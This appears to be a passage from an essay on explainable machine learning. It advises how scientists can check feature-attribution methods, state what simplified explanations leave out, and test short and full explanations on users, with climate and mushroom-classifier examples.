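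The next step is to compare the methods that pass. If they agree, the scientist has somewhat more reason to pursue a finding, although similar methods can share the same fault. If they disagree, the scientist should first check whether they measure the same thing. If they do, testing the model directly is better than going with the majority. For the North Atlantic, this could mean replacing the cool patch with average temperatures and seeing whether the network becomes more or less confident about the decade. The scientist should interpret the result carefully, because the altered map may look unlike anything in the training data.

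It makes sense to simplify the presentation only after that. A chart of the mushroom model could show the five most important inputs and give the combined contribution of the other 115. Readers would then know how much the short version left out and could ask to see the rest. If the most faithful explanation is too long to use, the scientist can ask a narrower question, as in Winikoff's contrastive explanations, or try an interpretable model.

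An explanation with fewer parts may not be easier to understand. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations of a system that detects fake reviews found written accounts easy to follow. Highlighted words looked simpler, but readers had to work out why those words mattered. Readers found the written accounts persuasive, which is a reason to also check whether the text is faithful to the system.

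Stating what an explanation leaves out can make it less appealing. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) compared ordinary explanations with ones that stated their limits. When the explanations scored the features behind one prediction, people rated the version with stated limits as less detailed. A conversational guide that explained the limits and added the missing information raised that rating again, but didn't change how easy people found the explanation to understand. A lower rating is no reason to hide the limits if it comes from readers noticing a gap that was already there.

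The last step is to test the short and full versions on the people who will use them. A climate scientist could ask colleagues to predict how the network would respond to a changed map, and show some of them an explanation known to be wrong. The scientist should record how long they take, how often they are right, whether they notice the wrong explanation and which version they prefer. If they do just as well with the short version and take less time, simplicity is a good reason to choose it. If its only advantage is that they trust it more, the scientist should keep the full version.
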